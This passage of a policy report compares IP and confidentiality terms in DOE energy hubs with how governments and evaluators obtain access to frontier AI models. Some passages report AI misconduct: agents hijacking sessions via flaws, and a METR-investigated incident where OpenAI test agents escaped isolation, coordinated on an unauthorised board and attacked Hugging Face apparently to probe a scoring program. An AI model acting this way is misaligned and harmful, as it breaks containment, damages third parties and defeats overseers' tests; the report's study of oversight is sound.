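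Company ties only partly explained delays in publishing. After adjusting for other factors, Blumenthal and colleagues found that the odds of a long delay were about a third higher for scientists with industry research relationships, and about three times as high for scientists who were commercialising their own university research. Universities and their staff also have financial reasons to wait, so many delays would continue under a rule that restrains only the company.

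In *Access to Research Inputs* (2015), Dirk Czarnitzki, Christoph Grimpe and Maikel Pellens studied 837 German scientists in several fields, including engineering. Scientists with industry funding were twice as likely as others to deny requests for research materials, data or similar inputs. The study is closer to the energy centres' work than a survey of life scientists, but it does not measure delays to papers.

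These studies link industry ties to secrecy but do not establish that the ties cause it. Companies may choose scientists whose work is already commercially valuable, and those scientists might have kept more secrets anyway. The surveys also rely on self-reports, and some respondents may not want to admit that they hid a result.

Defenders of confidentiality reply that companies would otherwise share nothing. If a company's materials make 20 papers possible and the company delays five of them by six months, science has still gained 20 papers. This is a good argument for short delays and for protecting recipes, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe the research that would have happened under other rules. The Critical Materials Institute reported that some candidate companies rejected its contract terms, but did not say whether confidentiality was the reason.

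The argument is much weaker when a company wants to delete findings. A company needs to keep its electrolyte recipe from competitors, but it can do that without hiding that the battery catches fire. If it refuses to join unless it can remove such a result, the 20 papers are less valuable than they look, because readers cannot know whether the most important finding is missing.

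## What the centres' records show about technology transfer

Most of the evidence is totals that the centres compiled about themselves, so it is hard to judge whether the hubs' agreements on ownership, licensing and secrecy helped companies use the results.

The totals also refer to different stages. A researcher who thinks she has invented something sends her employer a short confidential report called an invention disclosure. The employer may apply for a patent, and the patent office may grant it a few years later. A company may license the invention before or after the patent is granted, and may never sell a product that uses it. Fewer inventions reach each later stage, so a centre looks most productive when it counts disclosures.

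### Inventions at JCESR and CMI

The University of Illinois, which took part in JCESR, reported that the hub produced 70 disclosures, 32 patent applications and three start-ups in its first five years. Crabtree gave a DOE advisory committee higher figures in *JCESR Scientific Progress and Technological Impact* (2022). But when the hub closed in 2023, Argonne National Laboratory reported a number of inventions that was lower than both earlier counts of disclosures.

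CMI's leaders gave early totals in a Newswise article two years after the launch. Ames Laboratory's *Ames Lab accelerates commercialization of CMI technologies through Innovation Partnerships Program* gives a later count. It is undated but probably predates DOE's 2023 figures.

| Centre and date | Who counted | Disclosures | Patents | Start-ups or licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCESR, first five years | University of Illinois | 70 | 32 applications | 3 start-ups |
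| JCESR, March 2022 | Crabtree | 82 | 57 active | 3 start-ups |
| JCESR, 2023 | Argonne National Laboratory | 66 "inventions" | Not given | 3 start-ups |
| CMI, 2015 | CMI's leaders | 34 | 9 applications | 1 commercial licence |
| CMI, undated | Ames Laboratory | More than 120 | 17 | 10 licensed technologies |
| CMI, 2023 | DOE | Not given | 41 | 20 licensed technologies |

JCESR's last two rows are hard to reconcile. Argonne may have left out disclosures that nobody pursued, or counted overlapping ones as one, but it did not explain the figure. None of JCESR's totals includes licences, although the hub had pooled its patents to make licensing easier.

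CMI counted about one licensed technology for every 12 disclosures at the time of the undated article. Julienne Krennrich, who ran the Ames office for industrial partnerships, called the backlog an enviable problem. Ames then brought in a Houston company, Decision Frameworks, to review all of CMI's technologies and write development plans for a handful of them. CMI evidently had more inventions than companies were ready to license. Clearer ownership terms would have helped little if the inventions were still too far from being products for companies to take that risk.

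CMI's leaders credited their membership programme with the speed of the early inventions, because it got companies talking to scientists while the research was still being planned. They may be right, but they had no similar centre without a membership programme to compare CMI with, and the invention disclosures came from a period when any new centre would have been growing quickly.

### What JCESR's start-ups took from the hub

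JCESR named three start-ups that it described as based on its IP. Blue Current works on solid electrolytes, Sepion works on membranes that separate molecules by size, and Form Energy set out to sell a sulfur battery that could store energy cheaply for days. In its closing account, Argonne says only that JCESR inspired the three companies, which is a weaker claim.

The JCESR research behind Form Energy concerned sulfur, but the battery the company was preparing to install in April 2022 runs on iron and air. According to Crabtree, Form had by then raised $360 million and planned an installation with a Minnesota utility that could deliver 1.5 megawatts for 100 hours. Lithium-ion batteries on the grid typically run for four to six hours.

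Form clearly got people from JCESR. Its co-founder Yet-Ming Chiang was a member of the hub, and its chief technology officer and first employee were both alumni. Form may also have used some JCESR patents, but its founders met in the hub and then changed chemistry, so the hub's licensing terms contributed little to the company.

Argonne counted more than 350 JCESR alumni by the end of the programme. Some had gone to Tesla, Apple, Dow and Samsung and took their know-how with them without anyone signing a licence. Crabtree considered these alumni one of JCESR's most lasting contributions.

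Argonne also reported that JCESR's research had attracted more than $900 million in later funding, and called this a remarkable return on investment. At least $55 million came from DOE's applied offices and industry. Argonne did not break down the rest, which may include venture capital for the start-ups. Investors' money suggests that they expect a return, but there is no return until someone sells batteries at a profit or the public gets cheaper storage.

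### Who has used VERA

The Tennessee Valley Authority used CASL's simulations when it started Watts Bar Unit 2, which began full commercial operation in October 2016, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive Power* (2017). That was more than three years before anyone held a commercial licence for VERA. A count of licences therefore leaves out the software's first important use, which was by a member of the centre.

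CASL spent much of the time in between preparing VERA for other people to run. In 2019 it brought the software up to the nuclear industry's quality standard, NQA-1, which covers procedures, training and control of the code. Its staff wrote detailed manuals and, in February 2019, trained 35 people from the industry and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Bumpus, 2020, *CASL wraps up 10 years of solving nuclear problems*). VERA is too large to run on a laptop, so DOE also gave users access to a supercomputer in Idaho.

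Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced EPRI's commercial licence for VERA on 24 March 2020. The licence covers work for EPRI's member utilities, so it can serve many power plants. It was the first of six that CASL had issued by September, when eleven more were pending. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *VERA License* describes the standard offer to nuclear companies as a site licence, which lets a company distribute VERA throughout its organisation.

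Two larger numbers from the same period are weaker evidence of adoption. CASL had issued 400 test and evaluation licences to individuals around the world, who were trying VERA out and had not necessarily adopted it. Bumpus also reports that VERA had simulated more than 200 fuel cycles (the periods between refuellings), representing two-thirds of the US reactor fleet. The table in CASL's *Impact* lists 21 reactors and designs with about 150 cycles, and only 16 of the entries are individual US reactors, so "two-thirds" probably refers to types of reactor. These simulations were CASL's own tests of the software, so an entry in the table does not mean that the plant's owner uses VERA.

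VERA has remained in use since the centre closed. A users group took over training and support, and in 2025 the American Nuclear Society advertised a workshop at which staff from Oak Ridge and a private company, VeraCity Nuclear, would teach VERA and demonstrate new features for boiling water reactors, a type that CASL's published tests did not cover. CASL and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also finished a joint project on advanced simulation in 2020, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Consortium for Advanced Simulation of Light Water Reactors* (2020). That project could help future sales of VERA, since a plant owner may have to defend its calculations to the regulator.

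The most recent evidence of VERA's use is weaker. It is a post on a forum for nuclear workers, *ORNL’s modeling and simulation capabilities are accelerating nuclear deployment* (Marlin, 2026), which summarises a laboratory article about using VERA to help existing reactors produce more power. Nobody appears to have published a count of commercial licensees since 2020, so it is unclear whether the eleven pending licences went through.

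### Agreements, industrial users or software

CASL's success with users has at least three possible explanations, and they have different implications for anyone who wants to copy it.

The agreements are the least likely source of the demand. Oak Ridge could not license the whole VERA package to outsiders until the software's four main owners had an inter-institutional agreement. But Westinghouse, EPRI and the Tennessee Valley Authority were already partners, and they could try the software on their own problems while the owners were still negotiating. The agreement removed an obstacle to selling software that these companies already wanted.

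Having the users inside the centre probably did more for technology transfer. John Turner, one of CASL's original members, recalled that the companies asked for help without needing to be persuaded. They supplied the practical problems, and the Tennessee Valley Authority supplied the plant data. Doug Kothe, CASL's first director, thought the industry struggled to see how it could use a virtual reactor until VERA matched measurements from a real one. CASL would have found that comparison much harder to arrange without a plant owner as a partner.

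Yet CMI and JCESR also included companies, and neither has a product with a record comparable to VERA's. Software has some large advantages in technology transfer. Oak Ridge can copy VERA for a new customer at almost no cost, and an engineer can check its predictions against last year's data from her plant. A company that licenses a new magnet alloy has to make it in quantity, test how it ages and perhaps build a factory before it knows whether the alloy is profitable. CASL was also improving a familiar tool, since nuclear engineers had used simulations for decades, while JCESR started with battery chemistries that did not yet work.

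The most likely explanation combines the last two, in which CASL made a product that was cheap to try and the people who would use it helped decide what it should do. Three centres are too few to separate these causes. Showing how much each one mattered would require a software centre without industrial partners, or a battery centre with as much industrial involvement as CASL had.

### Independent reviews of the hubs

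The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Task Force Report to Support the Evaluation of New Funding Constructs* (2014) was an early review of the hubs and the most direct one from outside. It also examined three other DOE programmes. The task force's 15 members came from the board and from outside it. They read documents from DOE and other parties, including earlier external reviews, heard from the directors of all the hubs, and held two two-day meetings in person.

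They found that the new programmes had effectively brought together laboratories, universities, established companies and start-ups. They were less sure about the hubs' progress, where they saw both good and weaker examples. JCESR and CMI were still starting up, so this assessment is weak evidence about either.

The weakest case was the hub for energy-efficient buildings, led by Pennsylvania State University. After Congress raised concerns about its management, DOE cut it back to a $10 million consortium. The reviewers wanted strong leaders on site, clear milestones and a mid-term review that could end a hub's funding. They also noted cultural difficulties, especially when universities led large projects. DOE had offered large companies in this hub patent waivers much like those in other hubs, so reasonable patent terms evidently did not make up for poor management.

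The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board also warned DOE not to define success by papers or patent applications. It asked DOE to track the hubs' results consistently for five to ten years after funding ended, using evidence such as market share, sales of new technologies and where students went to work. For CASL, that period runs from 2025 to 2030, and for JCESR from 2028 to 2033. DOE does not appear to have published such a follow-up for CASL yet.

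The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed technology transfer across DOE's national laboratories in *Department of Energy* (2021). GAO found that DOE collected 79 measures of technology transfer but had neither ranked them nor matched them to its goals. Some people at the laboratories found the reporting burdensome. The audit also cites a 2015 commission that said the cost of collaboration and the immaturity of many DOE technologies held back transfer. This explanation is consistent with CMI's backlog.

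Resources for the Future's *Tracking and Evaluation of Research, Development, and Demonstration Programs* quotes the federal definition of an evaluation, which is a systematic collection and analysis of data to assess whether a programme is effective. The centres' totals do not meet this definition, because they record what happened and nobody has used them to work out what difference the centres made.

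### The missing comparison

CMI's laboratories and universities licensed 20 technologies, but nobody knows how many they would have licensed if DOE had given them the same money as ordinary grants. The hub deserves credit for five if they would have licensed 15, but it reduced licensing if they would have licensed 25.

Even the partnerships might have existed without the centres. Smith, Lai and colleagues (2016) studied which members had written papers together before joining a research centre, and suggested that new centres may build on their members' existing ways of working together. A paper by three JCESR institutions is weaker evidence that JCESR's agreements helped them collaborate if its authors had already worked together for years before joining.

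Grants from ARPA-E, DOE's high-risk research agency, have led to more companies per dollar than JCESR's funding, but the difference mostly reflects what DOE asked each of them to do. ARPA-E gives much of its money to companies with a specific technology to develop, whereas JCESR spent its second term on fundamental science. E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* reports that a National Academies review found that $4.2 billion in ARPA-E grants had led to at least 173 companies. That is one company for every $24 million, against one for every $80 million at JCESR.

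A fairer test would follow the teams that narrowly lost the competition for a hub and see what they produced with other money. Such a study would be small because each hub had only one winner, but it would compare teams with similar skills and ambitions. Pless, Hepburn and Farrell recommend better databases and new outcome measures designed for energy in *Bringing rigour to energy innovation policy evaluation*, which would make such studies easier.

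Outside events also change what counts as success. JCESR wanted a battery at one-fifth of the 2012 cost. Grid batteries then cost about $825 per kilowatt-hour, so its target was about $165. By 2021, ordinary lithium-ion batteries cost $137, according to Crabtree's figures. A JCESR battery that exactly met the target would have been more expensive than the technology it was meant to replace, though a much higher energy density could still have made it worth buying.

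### ESRA and CMI after 2023

JCESR's industrial partnerships had shrunk before it closed. At the start, four of its 14 partners were private companies. By 2022 only one of 19 was, although it also had more than 100 affiliates. Its 2018 renewal had moved it towards fundamental science, partly because lithium-ion batteries had improved so fast.

The Energy Storage Research Alliance (ESRA), which DOE selected in 2024 as JCESR's successor, has no companies as partners. Its partner institutions help govern the hub and set its strategy, so no company has a seat like the one Dow had in JCESR. Argonne's announcement on Business Wire mentions industry as a partner in training the future battery workforce, but doesn't describe an affiliates programme or a patent pool, though ESRA may have either. ESRA's budget is up to $62.5 million over five years, which per year is about half of what JCESR spent.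 DOE had asked for a hub devoted to fundamental science, so these differences are not evidence of how well JCESR's agreements worked.

CMI, by contrast, still has team members, affiliates and sponsors in its third term. If the term lasts the usual five years, DOE will have to decide on CMI's future by about 2028. The latest available totals are from 2023, so they do not show how companies that joined later have affected CMI's results.

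### Which arrangements have evidence behind them

The evidence for the individual arrangements is uneven, and the best of it comes from CASL.

| Arrangement | Evidence from results | What rests on the centre's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| One contact for jointly owned software (CASL) | Six commercial licences for a package with four main owners | How much time the single contact saved |
| Industrial users inside the centre (CASL) | Partners used VERA years before the first commercial licence, and plant data tested it | That the same approach would work for other technologies |
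| IP plan and confidentiality agreement signed before funding (JCESR) | Joint projects, but no comparison with a hub that signed later | That early signing caused the joint work |
| Pooled patent licensing (JCESR) | No published count of licences | That the pool made IP easier to manage |
| Paid membership for companies (CMI) | Some affiliates later joined the research team | That membership sped up inventions and licensing |

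JCESR's pool is the most ambitious of these arrangements and has the least evidence behind it. Argonne's closing account lists "IP bundling" among the hub's management innovations and partly credits those innovations for an award the hub won from the energy secretary in 2018. An award for management doesn't show whether customers wanted the bundles. Argonne could settle much of that question by publishing how many licences it granted from the pool and how many of those combined patents from more than one member.

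## How public bodies obtain access to frontier AI models

The energy centres could offer a company research money and rights in the results. A public body that wants to examine a frontier AI model has less to offer, since the developers are rich and the findings may embarrass them. US agencies also have no general power to demand a model for testing, so in December 2026 they still depended mainly on agreements that a developer could refuse to sign.

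Access to a model can mean several things. An ordinary customer types questions and reads the answers. A tester may get the model weeks before its release, or a version with weaker safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A refusal to help with a cyberattack shows that the safeguards worked, but not what the model could do if someone got round them. A researcher studying why a model misbehaves may also need its written reasoning, its weights or its training records.

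### CAISI's agreements with five developers

The US government's AI testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It signed its known agreements with developers under the first two names.

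OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing and Evaluation*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release. The two sides would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the memoranda were not legally binding.

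Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies those earlier agreements as the 2024 ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

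In June 2026, Meta was the last major US developer without an agreement, and the administration was pressing it to sign. Meta told Reuters that it hoped to sign soon, according to The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. It is unclear whether Meta signed.

NIST announced the agreements in press releases and does not appear to have published the text of any of them. The table separates what NIST has announced from what others have reported.

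| Question | Announced by NIST | Reported by others |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs? | CAISI and each developer | Meta had not signed by late June 2026 |
| What access does CAISI get? | Models before and after release, often with reduced or removed safeguards | No further terms |
| Who owns the tools and results? | Not announced | Not reported |
| What is confidential? | Some testing can take place in classified facilities | No further terms |
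| Who may publish? | CAISI gives feedback to developers, with no stated duty to inform the public | The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency |
| Who can end it? | Not announced | The 2024 memoranda were not binding, so either side could presumably stop |

The entry on transparency comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

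The missing ownership terms matter less than they would in a battery hub. CAISI's tests are unlikely to produce an invention that both sides want to sell, and US law gives no domestic copyright to test software that federal employees write as part of their jobs. The most valuable result is usually a finding about the developer's own model, so the right to publish it matters much more than ownership.

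### Who has published CAISI's findings

The institute published some of its early work under its own name. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart issued joint reports on two models they had tested before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In September 2025, NIST (2025) referred readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic for the security improvements that resulted from CAISI's tests. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined these flaws with another technique could take over the agent's session and impersonate the customer on other websites, and this worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

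The case is good evidence that outside testing can quickly make a product safer. But OpenAI wrote the public account, so readers cannot tell whether it left out any problems the testers found.

CAISI had more freedom to evaluate models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, because anyone can download their weights. That same month, it published a long and mostly critical evaluation of them without needing an agreement with the company.

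By November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research on models, according to an Associated Press article published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Congress had begun asking why in August. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently become involved in the centre's work and that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried the same account. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

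The lack of published reports may instead reflect CAISI's small budget and unstable leadership. It gets $10 million a year. One director lasted only days in April and his replacement resigned after a few months, leaving the office without a permanent director. CAISI still did some public work, helping to write new guidance for developers that autumn. Without the agreements' publication terms, outsiders cannot tell whether the reports were held back by the companies, the White House or a shortage of staff.

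### The 30-day review of June 2026

President Trump added a second route to access on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks.
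- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government can together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, nondisclosure and the protection and use of IP. It leaves the details to the framework and expressly does not create any power to license models or approve their release.

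Suppose a developer plans to release a new model to several banks and power companies on 1 March 2027. The developer could give government testers access on 30 January. If the testers found a serious danger on 25 February, they could warn the developer, but the order would not let them delay the release.

The White House finalised its voluntary AI testing framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the test metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the text on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A developer may have seen the confidentiality terms while helping to design them, but a university that wants similar access has no published terms to copy.

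The process also has few outside checks. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process with the right expertise can catch an error. She also points out that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The government has a reasonable case for keeping the tests classified, because a list of tasks that would help an attacker is useful to attackers, but that argument does not apply to the criteria for choosing partners.

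The order is also limited for safety research because its threshold concerns cyber capabilities. A model that misled its users but had weak cyber capabilities would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service also warns that 30 days may be too short to find some risks, and that developers can decline to take part.

A company's lawyers may see a risk in giving a model to a government that can restrict its sale. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, citing national security. There is no public evidence that voluntary testing led to the order. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply.

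### NIST's consortium and research partners

NIST also runs a much larger AI consortium, which it started in 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. Members normally join by signing a CRADA, a type of joint research contract that the energy laboratories also use. They contribute expertise to working groups and do not have to supply a model.

The group now called the SI Consortium commented on guidance that NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency issued in October 2026. The guidance gives developers ten voluntary practices for cases in which an AI agent, without being instructed to, undermines the controls on its work during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says that the feedback came from Task Group 8, which works on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. Like CASL's Industry Council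 before it, the consortium gives advice, which can improve a standard but does not let researchers examine a developer's model.

CAISI has a separate research agreement with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models. Their first joint product is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous.

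Scale withholds the questions from developers, because a model trained on them would score well without being better at chemistry. NIST set up a testbed in July 2026 that uses withheld data to prevent the same problem. The tester and the company therefore each have confidential information to protect from the other.

A public body that gets its tests from a company also has to consider who owns the company. Meta bought nearly half of Scale in 2025, so a test that Scale designs may be used to judge Meta's models and those of its competitors. Nobody has shown that this affected DualChem, but the energy centres would have called Meta's stake a conflict of interest and required a plan to manage it.

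*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. OpenMined generally sends the calculation to the data. A researcher submits a program, the data's owner runs it on its own computers, and the researcher receives only the results both sides have agreed to release. A developer could then let somebody test a model without handing over its weights, and the tester could keep the questions hidden from the developer. The method works best when the researcher knows in advance what to measure, and is less useful for investigating why a model behaves strangely.

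### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' consent. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, and more information about its relations with companies is public. The British government has published memoranda with companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. These are unenforceable statements of intent with few details about testing.

The institute has sometimes published results without naming the developers. In May 2024 it reported how well five models answered expert chemistry questions and how easily users could get round their safeguards, but identified the models only by colour names. Anonymity makes it easier for a company to accept publication, but it also prevents customers from using the results to choose the safer product and reduces the pressure on the company with the worst result.

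Governments can also share test results with each other. Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and the institute shared its results with its US counterpart under a memorandum between the two, as MeriTalk reported that year. A developer that agrees to testing by one government should therefore ask who else will see the results.

Google DeepMind's agreement with the institute in December 2025 was closer to a joint project in an energy hub. The company promised to share proprietary models, data and ideas for safety research, and the two sides planned joint publications. One research topic was how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Researchers can study this in more depth with the developer's help than by testing a finished product. But a developer that co-writes the papers has a say in their content, so joint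 research is a poor substitute for independent testing.

### DOE's agreements under the Genesis Mission

DOE has its own agreements with AI companies through the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The programme aims to speed up scientific research by combining AI models with the national laboratories' data, supercomputers and experiments. In December 2025, DOE announced memoranda with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

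The 2025 executive order required the energy secretary to develop standard partnership agreements, including CRADAs and agreements on sharing data and models. It also required DOE to set clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade-secret protection and commercialisation, including for inventions from AI-directed experiments.

Under US patent statutes, a large developer that DOE pays under an ordinary award needs a waiver to keep title to its inventions. US law also recognises only people as inventors, so a discovery made with an AI system may need a significant human contribution before anyone can patent it.

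These agreements mainly cover the use of AI models for science. Permission to use a model to design an electrolyte does not give a chemist the right to publish a study of how the model deceives its users. NIST joined the mission in August 2026, but it describes its part as work through two centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

DOE does have experience with AI safety work. Its nuclear security agency and national laboratories worked with Anthropic on a filter that distinguishes dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear power or medicine. In August 2025 Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in early tests and said it had begun using the filter on Claude. The exchange worked because the government supplied weapons expertise that a private company cannot easily or lawfully obtain, and Anthropic supplied a model and engineering that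 the government could not get elsewhere.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 could lead to more of this work. It directs the energy secretary and several defence and intelligence officials to help companies secure advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this help could include joint testing and research.

### The terms of independent evaluators

Some developers also let private organisations test their models. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has disclosed more about its terms than most. It has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

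METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 gives an example of the terms that can come with access to a frontier model. OpenAI provided the model before release, along with the model's reasoning and answers to questions about its training. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and said it had not applied to earlier METR reports.

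The approval right is stronger than any partner's right in DOE's model CRADA, which lets a partner object to a paper but normally requires a specific reason to block it. Readers of the GPT-5 report could at least take the condition into account. METR also said plainly which of its conclusions depended on information from OpenAI that it could not check.

#### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's most revealing use of access followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out.

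In a short investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken into its systems, but it could not have learned the agents' motive from its own records, because OpenAI held the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's conclusion about motive matters for safety because a developer that wants to prevent a repeat needs to know whether the agents were cheating for a higher score or doing something else.

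OpenAI published its own report on the same day, as did Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Three accounts are more useful than one, but all of them depended on OpenAI's records. The case is also weak evidence of how a developer would treat an incident that nobody else had noticed. The victim had made this one public before the investigation began, so OpenAI had much less to lose by giving outsiders access.

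#### Embedded evaluators and hired auditors

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more permanent arrangement in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators from outside organisations in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These evaluators could observe a model during training and internal use, before testers of the finished product have access to it.

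Amodei and Altman were still promoting independent evaluation firms in November, according to La Nación, but their companies could limit the firms' access or stop using them. It is unclear whether either company had an embedded evaluator working by December, or what that evaluator would be free to publish. Embedded evaluators would be less independent if the company could remove them for an unwelcome finding.

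The companies have given firmer dates for a different promise. On 29 September Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed on a timetable, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

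| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that stop models from using other systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim for an independent board committee to have reviewed compliance |

Each company will hire its own auditor. Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their finances, but the law sets standards for those audits and a regulator can punish auditors who fail to meet them. The accord has no such backing, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The announced milestones do not include a public report. An auditor may well see more of a company than CAISI does but report its findings only to the company's board.

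### Access by law in the European Union

In the European Union a developer that sells a frontier model cannot simply refuse. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, which it has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. It can use them in stages:

1. The Commission requests documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk at EU level, it can evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this on its behalf.
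3. The Commission can request access to the model through the usual software interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
4. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, and can ultimately restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market.

A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

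The Commission and its experts must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, expressly including source code, and may request only the data they strictly need. The developer keeps its ownership. It cannot end the evaluation if it dislikes the findings, although it could keep a future model off the European market.

Outside researchers gain much less from the Act. A university cannot use it to demand a model for its own study, and experts the Commission appoints have the same confidentiality duties. The Act does not require the Commission to publish its evaluation findings. It is unclear whether the Commission had used its power to evaluate a model by December 2026, so nobody can yet compare the quality of this access with what developers give voluntarily. A company under investigation may supply only what the law requires, while one that invited testers may also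 lend them an engineer who knows where the problems are.

### US state laws

American states have mostly required developers to disclose information rather than hand over models. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not require audits. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none can comply by saying so. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

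SB 53's rules on secrets work much like the two-version reports that nuclear companies file with their regulator. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar disclosure duties.

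Congress has not passed a law requiring AI models to be evaluated before deployment. The Congressional Research Service lists one bill, H.R. 6356, that would require this for certain models.

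## Which terms would carry over to public AI safety research

Suppose a government wants to fund a centre where university and laboratory scientists study models from several frontier AI developers. It could sign a separate agreement with each developer, as CAISI has done, or it could copy the energy hubs and have everyone sign the same terms before the research starts. The argument for copying the hubs has four premises:

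1. Repeated bargaining over access, ownership and secrecy delays public research.
2. Terms that everyone signs in advance remove this delay.
3. Developers gain enough from the centre to sign.
4. The terms leave researchers free to publish what they find.

No AI safety centre appears to have tried such terms, so any judgement about them must be inferred from the energy centres' experience and from what developers have accepted so far.

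### Whether contracts cause the delay

The hubs never measured how much time their early agreements saved. In its case study for the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE), JCESR credited its IP plan with open collaboration and faster technology transfer, but gave no figures. DOE wrote a *Model Intellectual Property Management Plan*, a set of sample clauses to help teams reach agreement more easily, so it evidently thinks these negotiations take too much effort.

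Contract delays matter most when the research is short. JCESR ran "sprints", in which a small team spent one to six months on a single question, such as whether magnesium ions can enter a manganese oxide electrode. Three months of contract talks would have doubled the time a three-month sprint took. AI studies can be just as short, and a developer may replace a model before a slow study of it ends.

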